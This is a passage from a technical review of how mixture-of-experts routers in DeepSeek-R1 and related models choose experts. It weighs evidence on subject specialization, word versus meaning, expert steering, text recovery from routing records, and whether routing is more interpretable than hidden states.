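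They also propose that the committee handles grammar and the logical frame of a question while other experts supply subject knowledge. In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" repeatedly went to committee members. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they counted a word only if it activated the same expert in at least three domains. That condition favours common words and almost rules out specialist terms, such as the name of a chemical compound.

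### How evenly R1 spreads its work

In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared R1-0528 with models from two other Chinese developers, using nine datasets on subjects such as maths, medicine, law and coding. They defined five metrics, and the table gives the averages for R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, another large reasoning model.

| Metric | What it measures | R1-0528 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
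|---|---|---|---|
| Routing specialization | How far expert use within one domain departs from even use | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Domain isolation | How different expert use is between domains (0 means identical) | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Normalized effective rank | How varied the patterns of expert use are across layers | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Routing stiffness | How strongly router scores line up with random noise | 0.000017 | 0.000020 |
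| N-gram expertise | How often one expert stays active for ten tokens in a row | 0.46% | 0.60% |

The paper concludes that Qwen's experts form separate modules, while R1's work together across subjects. The first two metrics are the main evidence for this. If the formula uses natural logarithms, R1's score of 0.24 is equivalent to a layer spreading its work evenly over about 200 of its 256 experts, and Qwen's 0.76 to about 60 of 128. The other metrics are weaker evidence. The stiffness score is an average over random signs, which is zero for any router with fixed weights. Consistent with this, the published values for Qwen3-30B-Thinking halve each time the number of random draws doubles. For n-gram expertise, the paper reports 0.46% for R1 in one place and 0.73% in another.

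The first metric, routing specialization, is misleadingly named because it only measures concentration within one domain. A model that sent every subject to the same few experts would score very high. Wang, Xu and colleagues take a similar kind of concentration as evidence of a "standing committee", and so against specialization by subject. The domain isolation metric does compare subjects, using the cosine similarity between their patterns of expert use. But if a model uses all its experts fairly evenly, as R1 does, those patterns overlap heavily, and the similarity is high even when some experts are clearly used more for one subject than for others. The recordings also stop after 1,024 generated tokens, which is often only the start of R1's reasoning.

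*DBES* also reports that accuracy on medical and legal tasks rose from 66% to 94.48% after fine-tuning that pushed the router towards the experts with the best scores. This experiment used Qwen3-30B, not R1. The 66% is the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, so the medical and legal training data could explain much of the gain.

### Amplifying experts for one subject

If an expert specializes in maths, giving it more weight might make the model better at maths. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) tested this on ten models with between 3.8 and 120 billion parameters. They included an early DeepSeekMoE model, but not V3 or R1.

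To find the experts, they first estimated how much each token of a question affects the model's loss, using the gradient at that token. They labelled the most influential 15–50% of tokens domain-specific and the rest common. Each expert $e$ then received a score for the domain $D$:

$$g(e) = P(e \mid D)\,\bigl[P(\text{specific} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e)\bigr]$$

The first factor is how often the expert runs in the domain, and the bracket is the share of its tokens that are influential minus the share that are not. For example, an expert that runs on 10% of tokens, 70% of them influential, scores 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.04.

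They tripled the router's weight for the highest-scoring expert in each model and tested the change on a tenth of the maths questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All ten models improved, by 3% to 45%. They then developed this into a method called DSMoE, which amplifies about 1% of a model's experts, and tested it on two Qwen models and OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models. The table shows average accuracy before and after.

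| Model | MMLU-Pro, maths and three sciences | GPQA-Diamond, three sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 81.7 → 83.3 | 64.4 → 69.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 69.6 | 51.9 → 56.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.4 → 67.1 | 52.5 → 79.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69.8 → 84.4 | 65.6 → 72.4 |

Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024 rose from 56.7% to 70.0%, and GPT-OSS-20B's rose from 50.0% to 77.3%. The researchers had chosen the experts using only MMLU-Pro questions, so the gains carried over to other tests of the same subjects.

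These gains show that changing a few router weights can help a model, but they are weak evidence that the chosen experts specialize in a subject. The score uses text from only one domain, so an expert that processes influential tokens equally often in every domain would score as high as a specialist. The main experiments also don't compare these gains with the effect of amplifying random experts.

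Some of the gains may have other explanations. The largest gain on MMLU-Pro was in chemistry, where GPT-OSS-120B went from 50.2% to 79.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the same score to 79.8%, and a method that amplifies experts linked to reasoning in general raised it to 78.0%. Since three such different changes had nearly the same effect, the original model was probably failing for a reason that had little to do with chemistry experts.

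On MMLU-Pro biology, GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.4% without steering and 78.7% with the 20 selected experts at five times their weight. Reducing them to a tenth of their weight should have lowered the score if they were the model's biology experts, but it rose to 77.0%. The 78.7% was the best result from several settings tried on the same benchmark, and amplifying 5 or 10 experts instead of 20 made the model worse than it was without steering. On GPQA-Diamond, the same model gained 36.8 points in biology, but this was only seven more correct answers out of 19.

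### How the choice of metric changes the verdict

A layer can have some experts that are used for every subject and others that are used mainly for one. Suppose a layer has eight routed experts, and we calculate each expert's share of the gate weight on maths and on law.

| Experts | Share on maths | Share on law |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 20% each | 20% each |
| D and E | 15% each | 1% each |
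| F and G | 1% each | 15% each |
| H | 8% | 8% |

Suppose also that the model scores 80% on both subjects, and that removing D and E lowers its maths score to 60% and its law score to 79%. The studies' methods would then lead to different conclusions about the same layer.

| Measurement | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weight going to A, B and C | 60% on both subjects | A common core does most of the work |
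| Jaccard similarity of the top three experts | 3/3 = 1 | No division by subject |
| Jaccard similarity of the top five experts | 3/7 = 0.43 | Considerable division |
| Cosine similarity of all eight shares | 0.77 | Mostly shared work |
| Scores after removing D and E | Maths −20 points, law −1 | D and E matter mainly for maths |

Removing experts comes closest to testing whether the model needs different experts for different subjects. The other measurements show where the router sends tokens, but an expert with a small share of the routing weight can still be hard to replace. Dong and colleagues' removal experiments on R1 are therefore stronger evidence on this question than the overlap figures from V2-Lite or the similarity scores for R1-0528, though none of these results is wrong.

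R1 seems to have a broader core than this toy layer. The 16 experts with the most gate weight differ between subjects, so R1 has no obvious counterpart to V2-Lite's small committees. Its subjects all use the shared expert and a large pool of routed experts that are used less heavily than the top 16. That would explain why the same half of the routed experts can serve many subjects fairly well, while removing a narrower group mainly damages one subject.

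An expert that runs while R1 solves a maths problem may therefore belong to this common pool. Calling it a maths expert requires evidence at least that it runs much less on other subjects, and preferably also that R1 gets worse at maths without it.

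## Does DeepSeek-R1 route by meaning or by word?

R1's routing depends on both the word and its meaning, but probably much more on the word. When researchers at Intel compared sentences in which a word kept or changed its meaning, R1's choice of experts differed slightly more when the meaning changed. On average, the extra difference was less than one expert for every two layers.

### The earlier view

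The idea that routing follows the word comes mainly from two papers published in early 2024. In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained their own MoE models with 32 experts per layer and plotted where the router sent particular tokens. The token "ed" went to the same few experts in very different words. So did "an", whether it was an article or the start of "another". One expert tended to receive "have", "has" and "had", and another "can", "will" and "would". A third received equals signs and line breaks, which are common in maths and code, so it seemed to specialize in those subjects. The researchers called this pattern context-independent specialization and also found it in an early DeepSeekMoE model, though not in Mistral's Mixtral.

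In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that specialized in particular subjects in Mixtral 8x7B. The router used the experts in nearly the same proportions for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy. In code, indentation always went to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers.

Mixtral's figures are also weak evidence that context affects routing. In a middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24–28% of the time, compared with about 14% in the first layer and 12.5% expected by chance. Neighbouring tokens are usually different words in the same context, so routing based only on the word would probably not send them to the same expert much more often than chance.

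Later papers have questioned the OpenMoE result. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) attributes it to insufficient training. The 8-billion-parameter OpenMoE model did score only 26.2% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, but undertraining doesn't obviously explain why DeepSeek's early model behaved the same way. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues, 2026) objects that the plots show only one layer, by default the third MoE layer. In DeepSeek's early model, that layer is close to the input, where a token's hidden state still depends mostly on the word itself.

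### Two tests of meaning

*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) tests R1 directly, along with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two sizes of Mixtral, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. In the title of the first version, released in February 2025, the Intel Labs team claimed that semantic specialization appears with scale. They gave the May 2025 revision its current, more cautious title and published it at a language-processing conference that November.

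The first test used 1,000 pairs of sentences from WiC, a dataset in which both sentences in a pair contain the same target word. The word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others, as in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". The researchers asked each model to define the word in its context. They also wrote the start of the answer, ending with the target word, so that the model was processing that word rather than beginning its answer some other way. They then counted how many experts the two sentences shared in each layer.

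The second test used SWORDS, a dataset of word substitutions, to change one word and keep the rest of the sentence fixed. For example, it replaced "glorious" in "My last show was glorious" with either "splendid", which means about the same, or "notable", which does not. If routing follows meaning, "glorious" should share more experts with "splendid" than with "notable".

The six models select different numbers of experts, so the researchers corrected the overlap for chance. Suppose a model selects $k$ of $N$ experts for each token. If it selected them at random, each expert chosen for the second token would have a probability of $k/N$ of also being among the first token's experts, so the two tokens would share $k^2/N$ experts on average. For an observed overlap of $o$ experts, the score is

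$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

A score of 0 means chance overlap, and a score of 1 means both tokens use the same experts. In R1, $k = 8$ and $N = 256$, so the chance overlap is 64/256 = 0.25 experts. Two tokens that share five experts score (5 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25) = 0.61. Each additional shared expert adds 0.13.

This correction assumes that the model uses all its experts equally often. If it uses some more often than others, unrelated tokens share more than 0.25 experts on average and score above zero. This affects the main comparison less, because subtracting one average score from another removes the chance term.

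### How large the difference is

In both tests, expert overlap was higher in all six models when the meaning was the same. The difference was statistically significant for every model (p < 0.001 for word senses and p < 0.0001 for substitutions). It was largest in the middle layers, where R1 showed the clearest and most consistent pattern of the six.

But the difference is small. The researchers plotted the average same-meaning score minus the average different-meaning score for each model, on an axis that runs to about 0.06. In R1, a gap of 0.06 would be 0.06 × 7.75 = 0.47 experts out of eight. Over all 58 MoE layers, that is about 27 of the 464 selections for a token. The gap must be larger than this average in the middle layers and smaller near the input and output.

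A small gap can be highly significant when there are many sentence pairs. Suppose there are 500 pairs of each kind, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the gap is about 0.006, so a gap of 0.03 is nearly five standard errors from zero, although it amounts to only a quarter of an expert. The p-values therefore show that R1's routing reliably differs between the two groups of sentences, but we could not tell from one word's experts which sense it had.

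Most of the overlap in experts does not depend on the word's sense. In the word-sense test, the plotted scores for the two DeepSeek models lie roughly between 0.4 and 0.8, whether or not the meaning changes. For R1, that means three to six and a half shared experts. The shared word probably accounts for much of the overlap, though the identical opening of each answer must contribute too.

These scores still rule out the strictest version of the earlier view, that routing depends on the word alone. A router that worked this way would pick the same experts every time the word appeared and score 1, as V4's hash-routed layers would.

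Olson and colleagues also report that larger models tend to show a larger gap, but six models from three families are weak evidence for a trend. Llama 4 Scout is an exception, with a pronounced gap despite being much smaller than Maverick. Besides being larger than V2-Lite, R1 has four times as many routed experts per layer and a different training history, and the researchers started its answers with different words because it reasons before answering. They did not test V3, so we can't tell whether R1's reasoning training affected the gap.

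### Sense or surroundings?

The WiC result is hard to interpret because a word can't change its sense without some change in the text around it. The two "carry" sentences also differ in topic, since one is about camping and the other is about sound. In the researchers' illustration, the two sentences with the same sense both contain "your camping gear". A router that responded to the topic or to nearby words could produce the same gap without distinguishing the senses.

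The prompts reduce this problem a little because the text immediately before the measured word is the same in both cases, so any difference must come from the earlier sentence, through attention. But requesting a definition also directs the model to the word's meaning. The difference could be smaller in ordinary text, without a request to define "carry".

SWORDS controls for context by keeping the rest of the sentence fixed, but the words being compared still differ in more than meaning. A model learns similar input vectors for "glorious" and "splendid" because they appear in similar texts, so their hidden states are already similar before the first layer processes any context. Synonyms may also be alike in length, frequency or formality. A router that ignored context could therefore still send two synonyms to similar experts.

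WiC and SWORDS each rule out an explanation that the other does not. WiC shows that something besides the word itself affects routing, and SWORDS shows that words with similar meanings get similar experts in the same context. But neither isolates the effect of a word's sense in its sentence. A router could produce both results by responding to general word similarity and topic. It would need no special mechanism for meaning, because similar hidden states lead to similar routing anyway, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick point out.

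A better test would change the context by the same amount in both groups. For example, replacing "boat" with "bridge" in "she walked along the bank to the boat" keeps the sense of "bank", while "she walked into the bank to the cashier" changes it. If routing still differed between the groups across many such pairs, matched for how much the rest of the text differs, that would be much better evidence that routing depends on word sense.

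### Word and context in other models

Hayashi and colleagues compared the two influences in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which, like R1, has one shared expert and selects 8 of 256 routed experts. They generated 851 complete programs from a single prompt asking for a C function that sorts integers. They grouped programs that compile to identical low-level instructions, so they could line up matching positions even where comments or blank lines differed.

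They measured overlap as Jaccard similarity. The table converts their averages to the approximate number of experts shared out of eight. Random selection would give an average of 0.25 experts in common.

| Tokens compared | First layer | Layer 14 | Layer 38 | Average of all 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same token, equivalent programs | 7.2 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Same token, non-equivalent programs | 6.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
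| Different tokens, non-equivalent programs | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

On average, putting the same token in a non-equivalent program changed about one expert, and using a different token as well changed nearly three more. The token had the least influence in the middle layers, which fits the peak Olson and colleagues found there in R1. Even in layer 14, identical tokens shared about twice as many experts as different ones, although Hayashi and colleagues describe context as dominant in the middle layers.

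All 851 programs are attempts at the same task, so their contexts vary much less than those of ordinary texts. Context mattered more as programs diverged. Identical tokens shared about 5.9 experts just after two programs branched apart, and about 3.6 experts 200 tokens later. These figures come from only 20 pairs of programs.

The higher overlap between different tokens in the middle layers may also come partly from a few heavily used experts rather than from similar meanings. In layer 14, one expert ran for 67% of all tokens. Two unrelated tokens would therefore both use it about 45% of the time. That expert alone would add an average of about 0.45 shared experts per pair, more than the 0.25 expected in total from random selection.

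In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) give context a larger role. They studied six MoE models, all much smaller than R1, and split each hidden state into two parts. One part can affect the router's scores. The other can't, because it is at right angles to all the router's vectors. Information about the token, its language and its position was mostly in the second part. In the middle layers, the part the router uses contained very little of it.

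They also followed the top-scoring expert through successive layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the colon took visibly different paths in Python type annotations, before lists or explanations, and in times of day. In GPT-OSS-20B, the English word "overseas" took the same path through layers 8 to 16 as two Chinese words with that meaning. So a sequence of experts can reflect a token's function better than any one expert. But the colon example has the same weakness as WiC, because Python code and times of day differ in much more than how they use the colon.

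The two groups measured different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict the large effect of the token in Qwen3.5. In R1, at most 256 of the hidden state's 7,168 dimensions affect routing, so most information of any kind is likely to be outside them. A little information about the token can still change several of the chosen experts. Ye and colleagues also looked only at the top-scoring expert, while Hayashi and colleagues counted all eight.

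Smaller demonstrations also show an effect of context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared "apple" in everyday text and in code, using GPT-OSS-20B. The experts chosen in the two contexts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), 86% of the experts for "bank" differed between a river context and a financial one. That model has 1,024 experts per layer. A single word chosen as an illustration is weak evidence about the average word, and even weaker evidence about R1.

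Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, compared routing at fixed markers in many answers by Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models. At the marker that ends an answer, fewer than 5% of the closest matches in Qwen3's routing came from answers to a different maths problem. At the marker where GPT-OSS begins its final response, fewer than 1% came from answers with a different reasoning-effort setting. But the researchers recorded the experts that ran while the model was predicting the marker, when the router was processing the token before it. That token could differ between answers, which may explain some of the separation between problems.

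### Recovering the text from the experts

If routing depends heavily on the word, we should be able to identify the word from the experts selected for it. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, tested this in GPT-OSS-20B, which selects 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. They trained a small network to identify a token from the list of experts that ran for it, without the router's scores or any hidden states. The network identified 63.1% of tokens correctly, from a vocabulary of about 201,000.

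A second network, which received the routing records of 32 consecutive tokens together, recovered 91.2% of the tokens. The first network's lower figure is better evidence of how much a token's own experts reveal, because the second network could also use the neighbouring records and learn which words usually follow one another.

These results show that routing carries a great deal of information about word identity, but they don't rule out that it also carries a great deal about meaning. Suppose "bank" activates one set of experts in sentences about rivers and another in sentences about money. A network could learn that both sets indicate "bank" and recover the word perfectly, even though the routing also distinguishes its senses. The main tests also used all 24 layers together, so they can't show whether the information comes mostly from the early layers, where we would expect the word to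 matter most.

Nuriyev and Kulp did not test a DeepSeek model. R1's routing records can hold far more information per token, so text recovery might well be at least as good, but someone would have to train a new network on those records to find out. Until then, people who publish or store routing records of private conversations should protect them as carefully as the text.

### Do particular experts control R1's reasoning?

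Olson and colleagues also looked for experts linked to whole patterns of reasoning, such as doubting an earlier step. They had R1 play DiscoveryWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. In the task they chose, the player must work out how a crystal's properties determine its resonance frequency, then tune crystals to start a reactor. From 100 steps of play, they collected the hidden states of 200,000 tokens just before the router in layer 7 and trained an SAE with 28,672 features on them.

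One feature was active on "Wait", "probably", "bet" and "attempt", and the researchers interpreted it as a pattern of uncertainty and double-checking. They listed the five experts that ran most often for each token and found that a small group kept recurring. They conclude, in an appendix that remains in the revised version, that experts specialize and also "control the presence of high level reasoning".

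The lists themselves are less tidy. The table shows some of this feature's tokens, along with lower-case "wait", which the researchers studied through a different feature.

| Token | Five most frequent experts in layer 7 | Shared with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 81, 89, 95, 133, 136 | |
| attempt | 15, 81, 89, 95, 133 | 4 |
| fail | 81, 89, 121, 133, 136 | 4 |
| 3 | 81, 89, 95, 136, 138 | 4 |
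| bet | 47, 133, 136, 138, 148 | 2 |
| probably | 48, 57, 101, 136, 138 | 1 |
| wait | 47, 133, 138, 148, 183 | 1 |

"Wait" shares four of its five experts with the digit 3, but only one with "probably" and one with "wait". If these experts handled second thoughts, "Wait" and "wait" should share more of them. This suggests that a word's written form still matters a great deal in layer 7, near the start of R1's 61 layers. The differences between word senses were largest much deeper in the network.

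The recurring experts 81, 89 and 138 were also associated with other tokens, most strongly "reactor", and "microscope" and "frequency" were among the top five for each. Olson and colleagues regard these words as the subject matter of the reasoning, which the SAE helps to separate from the reasoning itself. A simpler explanation is that these experts run often on any text from this game. Comparing how often they run on double-checking tokens with how often they run on all the others would help decide between the two explanations.

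A second feature, which the researchers linked to analysing hypotheses, raises the same doubt. For "hypothesis", "analyzing" and "scientific", the top five experts were always 11, 15, 81, 89 and 90. But three of these, 11, 15 and 90, were also in the top five for "formatted", "rejected" and "559", tokens from a feature the researchers found through "UUID", a type of identification code. The training data were also limited, with about seven tokens per SAE feature, all from one game.

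The order of events is also a problem for the claim about control. The SAE reads the hidden state before layer 7's experts run, so if it detects doubt at "Wait", those experts can't have put the doubt there, except indirectly by influencing words that R1 had already written. At most, they could act on a pattern that was already present.

The revised paper presents the case study in its main text as a qualitative analysis and claims only that the pattern is most often routed to a small set of experts. The evidence supports this claim better than it supports the claim that those experts control whether R1 checks its work, because the researchers never switched off experts such as 81, 89 or 136 to see whether the checking stopped.

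## Does routing show anything that hidden states do not?

Routing can't show anything about the text that isn't already in the hidden states, because the router computes its choices from them. It could still be useful, because a list of experts might be easier to read than a hidden state, and changing the list changes which parameters run.

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick doubt that routing is easier to interpret than hidden states. They explain mathematically why experts seem to specialize, then report three experiments in which routing patterns did not match what a person would expect.

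### Similar states get similar scores

Before any sigmoid or softmax, a router is a linear map. It multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $P$, whose rows are the experts' vectors. The raw scores of two tokens therefore differ by $P(h_i - h_j)$, which is small if the two hidden states are close. Proposition 1 puts a limit on the difference:

$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| \le \|P\Pi_r\|\,\|\Pi_r(h_i - h_j)\| + \|P(I - \Pi_r)(h_i - h_j)\|$$

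Here $\Pi_r$ keeps only the $r$ directions in which the hidden states of a sample of text mostly lie. The first term is the distance between the two tokens in those directions, multiplied by the largest factor by which the router can stretch such a distance. The second term is the contribution of the other directions, which is usually small.

Suppose the hidden state is $(x, y)$ and the router picks one of two experts, whose vectors are $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$. The raw scores are $2x + y$ and $-2x + y$. If we keep both directions, the second term is zero and the router can stretch a distance by a factor of at most $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$.

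| Token | Hidden state | Score of expert 1 | Score of expert 2 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 1) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| B | (0.6, 1) | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| C | (0.5, 5) | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| D | (0.02, 1) | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1 |
| E | (−0.02, 1) | 0.96 | 1.04 | 2 |

A and B are 0.1 apart, and their scores are 0.28 apart, which is exactly the limit. C is much further from A but gets the same expert, because its larger second entry raises both scores equally. So tokens that share an expert need not have similar hidden states. In R1, hidden states can differ in far more ways without changing the routing, because most of the hidden state can't affect it.

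D and E are only 0.04 apart but get different experts. The proposition limits only the difference in scores, so the selections can still differ when experts are nearly tied, which is common in real models. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed the minor directions from hidden states, keeping 1,200 of 2,048. The top-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. The rule that similar states get similar experts is therefore much more reliable for the top-scoring expert than for the sixth-ranked one.

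They checked the proposition on pairs of tokens from 16 web texts, in the middle layer of five models. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores, but so did some pairs with different hidden states. They also compared whole texts, 100 from the web and 100 about maths. Texts from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states, which would explain why they use different experts. On this account, an expert that runs mostly on maths does so because maths tokens have similar hidden states. The "standing committee" that Wang, Xu and colleagues found would likewise reflect what hidden states have in common across subjects.

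The abstract goes further and calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. "Necessary" is too strong, because many pairs in the paper's plots have different hidden states but similar scores.

The proposition also holds for any linear readout of the hidden state, including linear probes. It explains where specialization comes from, but it gives no reason to think specialization is uninformative. The hidden states also depend on the experts, because earlier experts helped produce them and training shaped both together.

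### How balancing hides what tokens share

Hidden states in the same text often have a large component in common. If the router responded to it, every token would favour the same experts. Proposition 2 shows that a balancing loss trains the router to ignore this component. It writes each hidden state as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the shared part and the individual parts $\xi_i$ average to zero. The simplified loss for $E$ experts and $N$ tokens is

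$$L = \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}(Ph_i) - \frac{1}{E}\mathbf{1} \right\|^2$$

This is zero when the experts have equal weight on average. If the raw scores are small, softmax is almost linear, and each expert's weight is about $1/E$ plus $1/E$ times the gap between its score and the mean score. Averaging over the tokens cancels the parts specific to individual tokens and leaves only the scores that $\mu$ produces. The loss is therefore lowest when $\mu$ gives every expert the same score. In that case $\mu$ doesn't affect routing, because adding the same amount to every score changes neither the softmax weights nor the ranking.

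In the toy example, the second entry already works this way. If expert 2's vector were (−2, 0) instead, a second entry of 5 in every token would raise expert 1's score by 5 relative to expert 2's, and the balancing loss would train the router to remove that advantage. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses the same fact about equal shifts to simplify the routers of existing models without changing which experts they select.

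The proof covers a router trained only for balance. Real routers also learn to help predict text, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect only a partial effect. They found signs of it in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which were trained with a balancing loss. The routers in both models responded less to the main shared direction than to the next few. The routers in Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which were trained without this loss, did not show this pattern.

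Moonlight has the same architecture as V2-Lite, so the two make a good comparison. But Moonlight and Trinity Mini were also trained with Muon instead of the usual AdamW optimizer. In Trinity Mini, hidden states did not become more alike in deeper layers, so its router had less to suppress. The contrast fits the theory, but it can't establish that the balancing loss made the difference.

### What changes in V3 and R1

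Proposition 1 also holds for V3, with small changes. The sigmoid has a slope of at most 1/4, so the affinities of two tokens differ by at most a quarter as much as their raw scores. An expert's bias is the same for both tokens, so it cancels when they are compared.

The limit on nodes doesn't affect the scores, but it makes the selection less stable. If two groups of experts nearly tie, a tiny change in the hidden state can replace every expert selected from one of them. The groups are also visible in V3's routing, which Yu, Guan and colleagues (2025) recorded for *Patterns behind Chaos*, a study of how to run large MoE models faster. Their map of which experts run together contains bright squares, which they attribute to the node limit.

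Proposition 2 carries over less well, because adding the same amount to every raw score does change the output of a sigmoid. In the toy example, token A's affinities become 0.88 and 0.50, and token C's become 0.998 and 0.982. If expert 1 has a bias of −0.02 and expert 2 a bias of +0.02, token A still gets expert 1, by 0.86 to 0.52, but token C gets expert 2, by 1.002 to 0.978. The two tokens differ only in the direction that raises both scores equally. A shared direction can therefore affect V3's routing when the raw scores are high enough to bring the affinities close together.

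V3 also relies on the biases for most of its balancing. If $\mu$ gives one expert a constant advantage, a lower bias can offset much of it without any change to the router's own vectors. But V3's small sequence-wise loss changes those vectors. Proposition 2 helps explain why such a loss works against specialization by subject. The tokens of a chemistry text probably share a component related to chemistry, and the loss trains the router to ignore it.

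In the experiments where Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick name the model that did the routing, it is never V3 or R1. The models they name include gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B, ERNIE-4.5-21B, Ling-mini and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, all far smaller than R1. The mathematics applies to R1 with the changes above, but the experiments on readability are only indirect evidence about R1.

### Three tests of readability

The first test used 30 problems from the February 2025 HMMT, a maths competition for secondary-school students, with solutions by 60 models. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran these solutions through three MoE models and recorded which experts ran. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the work in a layer. They then measured the Jaccard similarity of these sets, always comparing two texts processed by the same MoE model.

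Routing overlapped by about 60% between different models' solutions to the same problem, which means that two sets of equal size shared about three quarters of their members. The overlap was about the same between one model's solutions to different problems, and much higher between two solutions to the same problem by the same model. So which model wrote a solution affected routing about as much as which problem it solved.

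This is a good reason not to infer a mathematical method from a list of frequently used experts. But all 30 problems are competition maths, so their solutions have a lot in common. Two models may also solve the same problem by different methods, and we would then expect different experts. The test also doesn't show that routing is harder to interpret than hidden states, because similarity between hidden states might have followed the same pattern.

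In the second test, Ling-mini answered pairs of related prompts. One pair asked about different concepts in the same style, another asked for the same concept in plain or mathematical language, and a third asked for solutions to maths problems in different languages. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. During generation, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing on the prompts did not predict which pairs would diverge.

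In the third test, two unrelated prompts used almost the same experts in the late layers of gpt-oss-20b. The prompts were a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon. The experts differed once the model began to answer the exam question. In a related experiment, the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, choosing those that ran most often on one handwritten paragraph. The loss on prompts about four other topics rose by less than 10%, but it rose much more when the text included the model's answers.

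They suspect that the late layers are already preparing the start of the answer, which in gpt-oss-20b is nearly always the same. ERNIE-4.5, which doesn't reason before it answers, showed no comparable convergence. Removing the formatting that marks a conversation reduced the convergence in gpt-oss-20b. This explanation makes most sense for the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. It is less clear why the experts for the rest of the prompt should converge too.

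### Can we read a plan from R1's prompt?

The second test matters most for R1, because some of the early work on its routing looked only at the prompt. The summed maps that Dahlke and colleagues drew stop just before R1 generates the first token of its answer. Such a map is not necessarily a plan for the answer, even if prompts that lead to one kind of answer have a recognizable pattern.

The Ling-mini result suggests that two prompts could have almost the same map and still lead to very different answers. Adding up the tokens makes this more likely, because each token contributes only a small part of the map. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the word that tells R1 to answer in French instead of English may change every word of the answer, but it contributes only 0.5% of the map. The last token, from which R1 predicts how its answer will begin, also contributes 0.5%. R1 may then write thousands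 of tokens, each chosen partly at random, and its later routing depends on them.

A difference between two prompt maps shows that R1 processed the prompts differently. To claim that the difference shows what R1 will do, a researcher would also need to record the answers, or change the experts and see whether the answers change.

A model's routing on a prompt partly predicts its routing on the answer. In *ELDR*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2026) use this relationship to group requests that are likely to need the same experts, which makes generation faster. They tested three MoE models, none of them DeepSeek's, on two collections of requests. The correlation between an expert's use on a prompt and on the answer to that prompt averaged 0.69, compared with 0.18 when they paired each prompt with the answer to a random other prompt.

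Yu and colleagues also found a strong correlation between expert use in the two phases in V3 and three other large models. On average, the five experts that ran most often on prompts included about 60% of the five that ran most often on answers. But these figures come from totals over many requests. Experts that are popular on every subject could produce the same overlap, even if the experts used on one prompt were a poor guide to those used on its answer.

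These results are compatible with the Ling-mini test. One collection of prompts in *ELDR* covered code, maths, medicine and law, and the other covered many languages, so a randomly chosen answer to another prompt was often on a different subject or in a different language. Prompt routing can identify the subject and language of a prompt, which usually stay the same in its answer. The Ling-mini prompts were much more alike. A better test of whether routing reveals a plan would pair each prompt with answers to other prompts on the same subject and in the same language.

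### Information, legibility and control

This question involves three separate claims about routing: that it contains more information than the hidden state, that it is easier to interpret, and that changing it can change what the model does.

The first claim is false. If $X$ is the text, $h$ the hidden state entering a router and $R$ the router's choice, then $R$ is a function of $h$, and information theory gives

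$$I(X; R) \le I(X; h)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one quantity contains about another. When Nuriyev and Kulp recovered most of a text from its expert selections, they recovered something that the hidden states already contained. The inequality applies layer by layer, so a record of all 58 MoE layers in R1 may well contain things that the hidden state at one layer doesn't. The fair comparison is with the hidden states at the same 58 layers.

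Routing weights can be useful alongside hidden states without adding information. *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free* (2024) joins the routing weights from all layers into one list that represents a text, so that texts can be compared. Ye and colleagues cite its result that adding these lists improves representations based on hidden states. This can happen because a simple comparison of hidden states uses only part of the information in them. Routing weights can make a similarity that was already there easier to detect.

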